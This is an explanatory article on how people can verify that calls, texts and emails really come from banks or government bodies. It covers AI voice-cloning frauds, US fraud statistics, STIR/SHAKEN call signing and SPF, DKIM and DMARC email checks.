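# Authenticating organisations when AI agents and impostors speak in their name

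## The claims behind a message from a bank or a government

Authenticating an organisation means confirming that a call, message or document really comes from the organisation it names. Banks, tax offices, courts and police forces contact the public by phone, email, text message and app, and increasingly through AI agents that speak for them. Impostors use the same channels. Impersonation here means contacting someone while falsely claiming to be, or to act for, an organisation. Examples range from a crude text about an unpaid toll to a phone call in the cloned voice of a real official.

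An ordinary phone call can show most of the difficulty. A woman rings and says that she works in your bank's fraud team, and your phone shows the bank's number. She says she has spotted a suspicious payment and wants you to move your savings to a "safe" account while the bank investigates. Bank impostors often follow this script, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), a consumer protection agency. They persuade people that a security problem threatens their accounts, then direct them to transfer the money or deposit cash in a Bitcoin machine.

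The woman is making four claims, though she need not say any of them aloud:

- The identifier is genuine. An identifier is the phone number, email domain, sender name or web address by which a channel names a sender; here it is the number on your screen. If she has falsified it, that is spoofing, which is one form of impersonation.
- The identifier belongs to the bank, and not to a stranger who rented it last week.
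- The bank has authorised her to speak for it.
- What she tells you is what the bank means to tell you.

For short, these are the identifier, ownership, authority and content claims. Proving one does not prove the others. Suppose the impostor rents her own number and calls from it openly. Her phone company can truthfully confirm that she has the right to use it, and the call would pass a call-signing system like the one American phone companies use against spoofing. This proves the identifier claim, but not that the number belongs to the bank, that the bank employs her or that it wants your savings moved.

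In other frauds, the false claims come further down the list. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes business email compromise as a scam in which fraudsters break into email accounts or other means of communication to obtain unauthorised transfers. When a thief writes from a supplier's own mailbox, the address is genuine and belongs to the supplier, but the claims about authority and content are false. When a real member of the fraud team reads from the wrong customer's file, or an authorised AI agent invents a refund policy, only the content is wrong. A customer who sees a tick beside the bank's number may well take it as an answer to all four questions.

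Banks have long authenticated their customers as a matter of routine. Before an employee discusses an account, the bank asks for a password, a one-time code, a fingerprint or a date of birth, and compares the answer with something it has on file. Customers usually have no such record for checking the bank. Websites are the main exception, because the browser checks the site's certificate before it shows the page, and a bank's own app can do something similar. On an ordinary phone call or in a text message, the customer gets only an identifier, such as a phone number or sender name, and whatever the caller or sender says. The bank's routine check can even help an impostor, since people who are used to answering security questions for the bank will tend to answer them for anyone who sounds like the bank.

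### Two cases from 2026

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A phone call followed, apparently from a senior partner at a prominent law firm, who confirmed the instruction; the callers had used AI to reproduce the lawyer's voice. The chairman told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) takes this account from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and both banks declined to comment. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and raised the alarm, and authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped to recover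 about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing. (The two sums fall about €6 million short of the total.)

The authority claim was false because neither the chief executive nor the lawyer was speaking, and the content claim was also false. The identifier and ownership claims are harder to judge because Reuters does not report which account or number appeared on the chairman's phone. If the fraudsters had opened a new WhatsApp account and put the chief executive's name on it, the identifier claim was true and the ownership claim false. If they had taken over his real account, both claims were true. Asking a second person about an odd request is sensible, but here the supposed lawyer called the chairman, so the fraudsters supplied both the request and the check on it.

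The other case is much smaller. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reported in October that fraudsters in Osceola County, Florida, had cloned the voice of Steve Moser of the sheriff's office, left a voicemail for a resident and used Moser's picture. (The article calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff, so Moser is probably a captain.) Again, the report establishes that the fraudsters forged authority, by attaching a real officer's voice to a message he never gave. It does not mention the number that the resident saw.

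Similar frauds in Florida have relied on other forgeries. An Osceola County woman lost $34,000 to callers posing as law enforcement, and officials warned that such callers may spoof the sheriff's office number on caller ID, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say*. When they do, the identifier claim itself is false. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office warned residents about impostors who used the name of a real assistant chief deputy but left a callback number unconnected to his office. Anyone who looked up that number would have caught the false ownership claim.

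Voice cloning especially weakens the evidence of a familiar voice. People have always judged authority partly by recognising the speaker, but a chairman who knows a lawyer's voice can no longer rely on it. Cloning matters less when a stranger calls claiming to be from a bank's fraud team, because the customer has never heard her before and any confident voice would do.

### What the official figures count

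The FBI figures come from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, which received just over a million in 2025. The FTC combines reports it receives directly from consumers with reports from other agencies and companies, and it published separate totals for business and government impostors (FTC, 2026). The table takes the FBI's 2024 figure on government impersonation from Government Executive (2026), a news outlet that covers the US civil service.

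| Category | Complaints or reports, 2025 | Reported losses, 2025 | Reported losses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI: all internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| FBI: government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | about $405 million |
| FBI: AI-related, all crime types | 22,364 | $893 million | no figure |
| FBI: AI-related government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | no figure |
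| FTC: business impostors | no figure | nearly $1 billion | $866 million |
| FTC: government impostors | no figure | about $920 million | $789 million |

The FTC received more than a million reports of impostors of all kinds, with reported losses of $3.5 billion. Among business impostors, those posing as banks caused the largest losses. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to the wave of texts about overdue road tolls.

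Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in the FBI's AI category, and government impersonation accounts for less than 1%. Complaints that mention AI are also under 1% of all government impersonation complaints. People who impersonate officials may still manage well enough without AI, but the figures may also be low because the FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, and a victim who never suspected a synthetic voice will not mention one. The FBI notes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The category may also include cases where AI imitated nobody, such as a complaint from someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" product.

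The FBI does not list bank impersonation as a separate crime type. It assigns each complaint only one type, so a fake call from a bank may be counted under phishing and spoofing (191,561 complaints, $216 million), fraud by people posing as technical or customer support (47,794 complaints, $2.1 billion), or another type. The closest figures to a direct count are those for account takeovers, about 4,700 complaints and $360 million, which the FBI lists alongside a warning about criminals who pose as a financial institution's support staff. The FBI's totals cannot be added to the FTC's because the FBI's complaint centre contributes to the FTC's database, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to a congressional committee.

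The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Adjusting for unreported losses, the FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when reported losses were a little over $12 billion. The upper figure is very uncertain. For people aged 60 and over, who reported losses of nearly $2.4 billion, the FTC's estimates range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, and it says that nobody understands well how often people fail to report large losses.

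Bagdoyan (2026), testifying for the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, told the same committee in *Consumer Protection* that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate of how many occur. The FBI's complaint form has no predefined field for marking a complaint as a scam. About four in five people who reported an impostor to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Reports may rise because there is more fraud or because more people recognise fraud and report it.

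The most awkward gap for authentication is that none of these totals separates spoofed numbers from numbers the impostor rented or mailboxes he broke into. Nobody can therefore tell from them how much money a scheme would have saved by proving every identifier genuine.

### Signatures, certificates, registers and vetting

Schemes that try to prove one of the four claims use a small set of tools, which an imaginary bank, Northfield, can illustrate.

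Northfield wants its customers to be able to check that an announcement came from the bank. It creates two linked keys, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to everyone. The bank uses the secret key to make a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. Northfield is about to close branch 5, so its message is the number 5. To sign it, the bank raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. It sends out the message 5 with the signature 14. A customer's phone raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the message, so the signature is valid.

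If an impostor changes the message to 6 but leaves the signature alone, the phone still calculates 5 from the signature and rejects the message. To produce a valid signature for 6, he would need the secret key. He could find it by trial with numbers this small, but real keys have hundreds of digits to make that search impractical.

So far the customer knows only that someone with a certain secret key signed the message. An impostor can quickly make a pair of keys and claim that the public one is Northfield's. To guard against this, the customer's phone relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement from an issuer the phone already trusts that a particular public key belongs to Northfield Bank until a particular date. The phone checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, takes Northfield's public key from it, and uses that key to check Northfield's signature on the message. A certificate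 is one kind of credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about a person, an organisation or an agent.

How reliable a certificate is depends on how well the issuer vetted the applicant before signing. Vetting means checking whether the company exists, whether it controls the web address or phone number it wants to use, and whether the person filling in the form may act for it. An issuer that accepts forged papers will give an impostor a certificate that passes every mathematical test. Even honest vetting can approve a lookalike, an identifier that the impostor really controls and that resembles the organisation's own. For example, an impostor who founds a company called Northfield Banking Services can truthfully prove that the name is his.

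A register does a similar job without requiring a signature on each message. A regulator, an industry body or a company keeps a list of which organisation may use which identifier. Before delivering a text from "Northfield", a phone network might look up the name and block the text if it came from anyone other than the organisation registered to use it. The register is only as reliable as the vetting behind each entry, and it protects only people whose networks consult it.

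With good vetting, a certificate or a register entry can support the ownership claim as well as the identifier claim. To support the authority claim, Northfield would have to issue its own credentials to its employees and AI agents, setting out what each may do in its name. A signature cannot settle the content claim. It can show that nobody has altered a text since the key holder signed it, but a mistaken instruction, or one that a thief typed into the bank's own system, carries the same valid signature as a correct one.

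Keys also get stolen, and staff leave, so a credential or registration sometimes has to be withdrawn before it expires. This is called revocation. If a thief copies Northfield's secret key, Northfield tells the issuer, which publishes the revocation in a list. The relying party, meaning the person, device or system that must decide whether to trust a claimed identity, then has to find out. A phone that checks the list once a day will accept the thief's signatures until its next check, and one that never checks will accept them until the certificate expires.

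## Signed caller ID: how it works and what it has stopped

An American phone call usually passes through several phone companies. More than a thousand companies make up the network, according to *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024), and traditionally they told one another little about a caller except the number the caller claimed. Each company's records showed only which neighbouring company had delivered a call. If a call arrived showing Northfield Bank's number, the last company in the chain could not easily tell whether Northfield had made it.

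Engineers designed STIR/SHAKEN, the call-signing system now used in the United States, to close that gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, produced the STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) protocols. ATIS, a telecoms standards body, and the SIP Forum then wrote SHAKEN, the specification for using those protocols on working phone networks. After Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ordered them to adopt the system by 30 June 2021, with exceptions for smaller ones. Congress was mainly worried about robocalls, automated calls that typically play a recording, but the signature works the same way on calls that a person dials by hand.

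### One call from start to finish

Suppose Northfield's fraud team rings a customer. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules that also explains the existing ones, describes what should happen:

1. Northfield's phone company, the originating company, decides how far it can vouch for the call and chooses attestation level A, B or C. An attestation is a phone company's signed statement of what it knows about a caller and the caller's right to the number.
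2. The company writes a short token that contains its own name, the number the customer will see and the attestation level. It signs the token with its secret key.
3. It puts the token in the message that sets up the call, along with the web location of the matching public key.
4. Companies in the middle of the route pass the token on with the call.
5. The customer's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone on the route has changed the number in the token.

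The customer's phone company can then use the result, and what it knows about calling patterns, to decide whether to block the call or label it a likely scam.

| Level | What the signing company states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, it can identify the customer, and the customer's number is one it is directly responsible for | Northfield calls from a number that its own phone company assigned to it |
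| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but it cannot vouch for the number | Northfield makes calls through a second phone company and displays its main number, which came from the first |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller | An American company passes on a call that reached it from a foreign network |

Level A is good evidence for the identifier claim but much weaker evidence for the other three. The token contains the name of the phone company, say Acme Telecom, but not the name of the customer who rents the number. Acme should know who that customer is and be able to tell an investigator. Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark.

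The impostor who rents her own number therefore gets level A legitimately. If she displays Northfield's number instead, an honest phone company will give her call a B at best, because it never assigned her that number. But Northfield's own calls may also get a B, because American rules allow a business to show its main number in place of a line it uses only for outgoing calls. The customer's phone company therefore cannot treat every B as a forgery.

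### Who may sign

To sign calls, Acme needs a certificate. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the rules for getting and keeping one. The authority chooses a policy administrator, currently the company iconectiv, to apply the rules. If Acme qualifies, iconectiv gives it a permit, officially a Service Provider Code token. Acme shows the permit to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, and Acme has to show a valid permit for each new one.

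Acme may hire a specialist to sign its calls, but Acme must choose the attestation levels itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate. If the specialist used its own certificate instead, the token would identify the specialist, and an investigator would have to ask the specialist which client had handled the call.

All of this vetting applies to phone companies, not to Northfield or the woman who impersonates it. Whichever phone company takes her on as a customer must check her. The FCC requires phone companies to know their customers and to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, but it has let each company decide what that involves. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on more specific identity checks.

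STI-GA (2026), the governance authority's annual report, counted more than 1,900 authorised companies. In April 2026, 10,872 companies had filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of phone companies and their plans for preventing illegal calls. The gap of nearly 9,000 is not a count of companies breaking the signing rules, because some have no internet-based network on which to sign and some share an owner with another company on the list. The FCC is also looking into whether some filings are dummies that fraudsters keep ready to use quickly. Two hardship exemptions also remain. One covers companies that cannot obtain a permit, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), and the other covers small companies whose customers call by satellite.

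### Why signatures disappear on the way

The token travels in a type of set-up message that only internet-based phone networks use. Older networks use different signalling, which has no place for the token. Northfield's phone company may sign a call correctly, and the customer's phone company may be ready to check it, but if any company between them uses old equipment, the call arrives without the token, and the customer's phone company cannot recover it.

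INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations that represent competitors of the largest carriers, told the FCC that these older links undermine signing. They also said that smaller companies are at a commercial disadvantage, because they often cannot offer their customers the protection of signed calls that the largest carriers exchange with one another. Haraburda, a product lead at TNS, which sells call-analysis services to phone companies, reports that in 2025 carriers signed 85% of the traffic between large companies but 17.5% of the traffic between small ones. Of the signed calls between large companies, 93% had level A. By the middle of 2026, according to TNS (2026), the signed share was around 20% for smaller carriers and still about 85% for the seven largest. A TNS manager says that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus", since replacing old equipment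 costs money whether a company has a million customers or a thousand.

Some companies may also prefer the old non-internet links. TransNexus argues in *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, its summary of submissions to the FCC, that some signing companies use non-internet routes to "launder" their identity out of the calls they carry. TransNexus sells signing software, so it would gain from a rule against the practice, but several groups that do not sell such software also asked for action. A coalition of banking, lending and debt-collection associations, joined by the National Consumer Law Center, wants the FCC to ban routing that strips signatures. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet phone companies, wants every phone company to move to internet technology by the end of 2028 or two years after new rules take effect, whichever is later.

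A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of fraud for the bank's customers. Northfield cannot tell people to hang up on unsigned calls, because many of those calls will be its own.

### What two honeypots recorded

Prasad and colleagues studied who was signing unwanted calls and whether there were fewer of them. They used honeypots, which are sets of phone numbers that exist only to record who calls them. Their Robocall Observatory received 10.06 million calls between April 2019 and late May 2024. It answered some with a recorded "Hello" and then stayed silent. A commercial honeypot called RRAPTOR received 948,775 calls between January and May 2024 and answered all of them with prerecorded phrases to keep the caller talking. Many robocalls now wait for a reply before they continue. One call to the Observatory asked for the business owner and hung up after six seconds of silence. RRAPTOR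 replied to a similar call, which then gave a name and a supposed employer.

| Calls in 2024 | Level A | Level B | Level C | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRAPTOR | 44.3% | 12.8% | 24.5% | 18.4% |
| Robocall Observatory | 51.2% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 20.7% |

About half of these unsolicited calls carried the highest attestation. Not all of them were illegal, since honeypots also receive wrong numbers, pharmacy reminders and calls for a number's previous owner. Still, the figures in the table give little reason to think that a signature distinguishes welcome calls from unwelcome ones.

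The share of calls to the Observatory that were signed rose from about 60% in November 2021, when the Observatory began recording signatures, to about 80% in May 2024. Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocallers adapted, citing a growing use of legitimate numbers for bulk calling. That is plausible, but the rise alone does not prove it. Phone companies were installing signing equipment during the same period, so unsigned calls would have become signed even if robocallers had changed nothing.

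Over the five years, the volume of calls fell by between 25% and 50%. Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the decline to any single factor, because the period included the signing deadline, a campaign of enforcement against phone companies and an improvement in tracing calls. Despite this decline, the FTC's figures for money lost to fraud rose between 2022 and 2023.

The honeypots also recorded how quickly callers discard numbers, which matters because signing a number is less useful if the caller soon switches to another. Prasad and colleagues calculated how many calls to the honeypots a phone company could have stopped by blocking every number that consumers had reported to the FTC. Even if each report had arrived before the call, blocking would have stopped at most 21.1% of calls to the Observatory and 12.1% of calls to RRAPTOR. In practice, the reports often came after the call.

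### What happened when regulators traced the calls

Enforcement did better, at least against the campaigns it reached. Investigators trace a call by starting with the company that delivered it and asking each company in turn where it got the call. The Industry Traceback Group coordinates the requests, and companies must answer within 24 hours. A valid signature can shorten the search because investigators can start with the company that signed the call.

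In Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 enforcement actions against gateway companies, which bring foreign calls into the American network, and published 1,353 recordings of traced calls. Prasad and colleagues used software to group honeypot calls that played the same or nearly the same recording. They called each group a campaign and looked for matches among the FTC's recordings. The targeted campaigns accounted for 5.5% of the grouped calls at the Observatory, a large share for 31 actions, and about 99% of those campaigns stopped.

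That last figure is hard to interpret because a campaign is defined by its recording, so a gang would count as having stopped if it recorded a new script or had simply finished with the old one. A comparison with similar campaigns that the FTC left alone would help to separate these cases, but the study does not include one. The surviving campaigns also show how a caller can avoid a single company's ban. One recording, which threatened to cut off the listener's electricity within 30 minutes, reached the Observatory through ten originating companies. Most of the surviving campaigns impersonated Amazon.

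The other problem was delay. Of the 101 FTC campaigns that appeared at the Observatory, 96 had called it before the earliest matching call in the FTC's files, and the average gap was 387 days. The FTC acted even later because it first had to trace the calls, so a campaign might run for more than a year before anyone told a phone company to stop carrying it.

### How much level A changes the odds

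The most useful source of newer figures is TransNexus, which publishes monthly statistics from the phone companies that use its software. The figures cover only those companies, so they may not represent the whole country. The table compares TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) with its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Calls received by TransNexus customers | July 2026 | August 2026 |
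|---|---|---|
| Signed on arrival | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| Robocalls among all calls | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Robocalls among level A calls | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Robocalls among level B calls | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Robocalls among level C calls | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Level A among calls that the ten most prolific robocall signers signed | 98.6% | 71% |

The figure in the bottom row should worry anyone who trusts level A, but it varies widely. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) it was 63.8%. TransNexus also ranks those ten companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls, so a small company with a few bad customers can make the list ahead of a large one that carries far more robocalls.

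The signed share also changed, from 44.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* to 42.3% in April 2026, and then rose 12 points by July. The number of companies signing calls grew by only 1.8% in July, so new signers probably explain little of the jump. Calls may have taken more modern routes, or TransNexus may have gained customers with better connections. It described its data as coming from "well over a hundred" phone companies in December and "hundreds" by April.

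For robocalls, at least, level A carries some information. In July, robocalls made up 3.5% of all calls but 1.7% of level A calls, so knowing that a call had level A cut the odds that it was a robocall roughly in half. The ratio was nearly the same in August. A phone company that handles millions of calls a day can make good use of a clue like this, especially in combination with others.

The same discount shouldn't apply to the woman from the "fraud team", because she calls customers one at a time instead of robocalling them, and she can choose a phone company that will give her level A. A honeypot would probably never receive her calls, because its numbers don't belong to anyone with savings to steal.

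The value of level A to her victim depends on how often impostors get it compared with the real bank, which neither TransNexus nor the honeypot study measured. Suppose that one in five calls claiming to come from Northfield's fraud team is fake, so the odds of a fake are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If impostors were half as likely as the bank to have level A, seeing it would lower the odds to 0.125. If they were just as likely to have it, the odds would not change. And if Northfield's calls often lost their signatures on old equipment while the impostors used phone companies with modern equipment, seeing level A would raise the odds that the call was fake.

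The customer's phone company can judge a call better by checking the level and the number together. When a call shows Northfield's published number and has level A, an impostor can have made it only if someone signed the call wrongly, broke into a calling system or took over the bank's line. That is much harder than renting a number. But an impostor who knows this will avoid the bank's number and rely on her script, and most customers do not know their bank's outgoing numbers by heart. Phone companies are starting to send verified caller names with signed calls, to try to show customers who is calling when the number alone does not.

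### When companies sign what they should not

A fraudulent call can carry level A for two reasons. The impostor may have rented the number, so the phone company vouches for it truthfully but has failed to notice what she wanted it for. Or the company may vouch for a number when it had no basis for doing so. Stricter signing rules can deal with the second problem, but the first calls for better vetting of customers.

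According to the FCC (2025), robocallers have got around caller ID authentication by taking advantage of the growing number of internet phone companies with access to real phone numbers. T-Mobile told the FCC that it had also seen spoofed calls with level A. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* lists about 75 calls traced by the Industry Traceback Group that year that had a spoofed number with level A. About 45 spoofed calls with level A came from a hacked calling platform. In about 1,000 cases, a company further down the route had attached level A or B instead of the originating company. A few companies kept signing calls with revoked certificates.

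Seventy-five is a small number, but it is weak evidence of how common such calls are. The Traceback Group investigates a few hundred calls a month and picks them because they look illegal, so they don't represent ordinary traffic.

Some bad signing happens because phone companies make money from the calls. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that originating carriers earn their income from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A carrier that turns away a suspicious customer loses revenue, while the cost of the fraud falls on other companies' customers. Numeracle wants independent firms to do the vetting, a service it could sell, but the incentive it describes is real. The FCC takes a similar view of companies that accept calls from other phone companies. It cites SK Teleco, a company whose scam calls others kept carrying even after they had learned from repeated traces where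 the calls came from.

ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks illegal calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data, and 45 carriers for 90%. If those proportions hold more widely, regulators could greatly reduce illegal calls by acting against a few dozen carriers, provided that the people running them do not return under new names.

### The FCC's efficacy report and its 2026 proposals

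The TRACED Act requires the FCC to tell Congress every three years how well call authentication works. The first report, in 2022, said the system was effective when companies used it properly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. The second came in December 2025, after 13 groups had commented. Eight complained about older networks on the route and five about improper level A signing. The FCC later cited the second report on the benefits of signing, which include help with traceback and information for call-blocking software. It also cited the report on how trust breaks down, which happens when originating companies leave calls unsigned or choose the wrong level, when other companies accept those calls anyway, and when the last company does not check the signature.

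In May 2026 the FCC proposed new rules to deal with these failures. They are still proposals, and the FCC asked for comments on nearly every detail. According to its fact sheet, *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), the changes to attestation are meant to make it more trustworthy. The FCC would write levels A, B and C into its rules, specify what a company must do before it may use each, and prohibit improper attestations. The company that serves the caller directly would have to choose the level. Other companies would have to refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks, and nobody could deliberately send a call over a route that drops the signature.

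The longest part concerns upstream companies, meaning those from which a phone company receives calls. At present a company must take reasonable steps to ensure that an upstream company is not sending it a "high volume" of illegal traffic. The FCC would remove the words about volume and require effective measures against any illegal calls. Suppose Acme Telecom asks a large carrier to accept its calls. The carrier would have to:

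- collect Acme's legal name, a physical address that is a real place of business, its financial details and the names of everyone who owns 10% or more of it;
- speak to at least one of Acme's owners or managers, and look for warning signs such as a copied website, AI-generated staff photographs or payment in cryptocurrency;
- check whether Acme has a filing in the FCC's database, a signing permit if it claims to sign, and a history of enforcement actions;
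- monitor Acme's calls afterwards, and cut it off if the evidence gives reasonable grounds for thinking that it is sending illegal ones.

The carrier would have to give Acme five business days' notice before cutting it off. The FCC suggests a limit of 30 days for acting on new evidence, while ZipDX wants 72 hours for an upstream company to resolve a problem. Even 72 hours is a long time to let a bank impersonation campaign run, but quicker disconnection means more mistakes, and Acme may have thousands of honest customers. The FCC asks whether carriers might use the rules to shut out competitors and whether small companies could afford to comply. It also asks whether fraudsters could hide behind several layers of shell companies, or mix illegal calls with legal ones to stay below any threshold, which seem to me the harder questions.

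The FCC would also supervise the governance authority, which it had left to run itself since the signing mandate began. In 2020 the FCC said it did not yet know what problems might arise. It now believes the authority's policies let in too many bad companies. It would require stricter checks before a company gets a permit and more action to revoke permits afterwards. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) supports the effort, arguing that inconsistent adherence to the system undermines trust in verified calls.

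### Cutting companies off

While it considers these rules, the FCC has been using a power it already has. American phone companies may accept calls only from companies with a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so when the FCC removes a filing it effectively disconnects the company. The removals in autumn 2026 had several different grounds:

- On 2 September the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies that had failed to correct deficient filings.
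- In early October it ordered other companies to block Digital Solutions, which had neither dealt with suspected illegal robocalls nor corrected its certification, as Keith (2026), in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, reported.
- Later that month it banned Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive and illegal methods, according to D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*.
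- On 13 November it removed eight companies that had ignored repeated traceback requests, and gave the rest of the industry two days to block their calls.

The November action brought the number of companies removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. Most were removed in August 2025, when the FCC (2025) removed over 1,200 of the 2,411 companies it had told in December 2024 to correct their filings or explain themselves. Bad paperwork is a reasonable ground for removal, but it does not show that a company was carrying scam calls. There is better evidence against the 185 companies that the FCC removed earlier the same month, because each had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a suspicious call, as its gateway into the country or as a company that did not respond.

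Removal from the database does not automatically end a company's right to sign calls. When STI-GA reviewed the removed companies, it found only 52 that might have to lose their permits, and it revoked just a few. Some had let one filing lapse while keeping another under the name of an owner or affiliate. The low number also suggests that most of the removed companies had never signed calls. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) voted for proposals to make it harder for bad companies to get into the database. This would help with a complaint from ACA International, a debt collectors' association, that banned operators reappear as new companies.

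### What its defenders say signing is for

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN think much of the criticism faults it for failing to do something it was not designed to do. In its review of the 2025 tracebacks, TransNexus notes that the standard is meant to identify the company that put a call on the network, in a way the company cannot later deny, and to record how far that company can vouch for the caller. It does not require the caller to be honest. On this view, a signed robocall is a partial success because investigators know which company to ask about it. ZipDX adds that phone companies could keep a record of each signer's past calls and use it to decide how to treat new ones.

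I think this reply is mostly right. The originating company had signed the call in 65% of the 2025 tracebacks, so in those cases an investigator could in principle go straight to that company instead of tracing the call back along its route. Signing also makes it harder to display someone else's number with a level A attestation, although nobody seems to have measured how much spoofing this has prevented. The reply is weaker where an old network has dropped the signature or a company further along the route has signed in the originator's place, because the investigator must then ask one company after another.

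Signed caller ID helps the bank's customer mainly after a fraudulent call. If the caller rented the number from the phone provider Acme, investigators can use the signature to trace the call to Acme, which has 24 hours to answer them. If Acme has good records, it can give them the caller's name. If the caller signed up with false papers, they may get no further than Acme, and by then the customer's savings are probably in someone else's account.

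## Email sender verification: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email carries two sender addresses. The From address is part of the message and is the one you see. Mail servers pass the envelope address to each other during delivery, and most people never look at it. The original email system let a sender write anything in either place, so an impostor could put Northfield Bank's address in the From line as easily as his own.

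Mail companies now use three checks against forged sender addresses. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) tests whether the server delivering a message may send mail for the domain in the envelope address. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) tests whether a domain has signed the message. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) tests whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the visible From line. It also lets the owner of the From domain state what should happen to messages that fail this test.

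SPF, DKIM and DMARC all depend on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. Normally only the people who control a domain can publish entries for it there.

### How each check works

For SPF, Northfield publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server contacts Gmail and gives an envelope address at northfield.example, Gmail checks whether the server's IP address is on the list. SPF alone does little to protect the bank's customers, because it does not check the From line. An impostor can use his own domain in the envelope address, pass SPF for that domain, and still show the reader Northfield's address in the From line.

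For DKIM, Northfield's server signs the body of the message and some of its headers, including the From line, and adds the name of the signing domain. Gmail fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and checks the signature. A DKIM signature can identify the bank's own domain, whereas the signature on a phone call identifies only the caller's phone company. Nobody vets the bank first, since anyone who controls a domain's DNS entries can publish a key for it.

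A valid DKIM signature is not enough either, because any domain can sign any message. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* that when a signature is missing, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender never uses DKIM or is an impostor.

DMARC checks SPF and DKIM results against the From address that the reader sees. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if at least one of SPF and DKIM passes for a domain that aligns with the one in the From address.

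The owner of the From domain chooses whether alignment is strict or relaxed. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they share an organisational domain, which is usually the name the organisation registered. For example, news.northfield.example aligns with northfield.example only under the relaxed rule. Nearly all owners find relaxed alignment sufficient, according to Herr and Levine.

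### A bank and its mailing company

Suppose Northfield hires a company called Postmill to email Northfield's customers when their statements are ready. The From line shows northfield.example. Postmill puts its own domain on the envelope so that undeliverable messages come back to Postmill.

If the two companies have set things up properly, Northfield has published a public key in its DNS records, and Postmill uses the matching private key to sign each message as northfield.example. When Gmail checks a message, SPF passes for postmill.example, which does not align with the From line. DKIM passes for northfield.example, which does align, so the message passes DMARC.

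Suppose someone at Postmill starts a new campaign and forgets to switch on Northfield's signature, so the messages carry Postmill's instead. SPF and DKIM both pass, but for postmill.example, so the messages fail DMARC even though Northfield approved the content.

| Message with northfield.example in the From line | SPF passes for | DKIM passes for | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement notice, set up properly | postmill.example | northfield.example | Pass |
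| Statement notice with the wrong signature | postmill.example | postmill.example | Fail |
| Impostor's message | the impostor's domain | the impostor's domain | Fail |

Gmail cannot tell the bank's badly configured notice from the impostor's forgery using these checks alone. Northfield wants Gmail to discard the forgery, but the same instruction would make Gmail discard the notice too.

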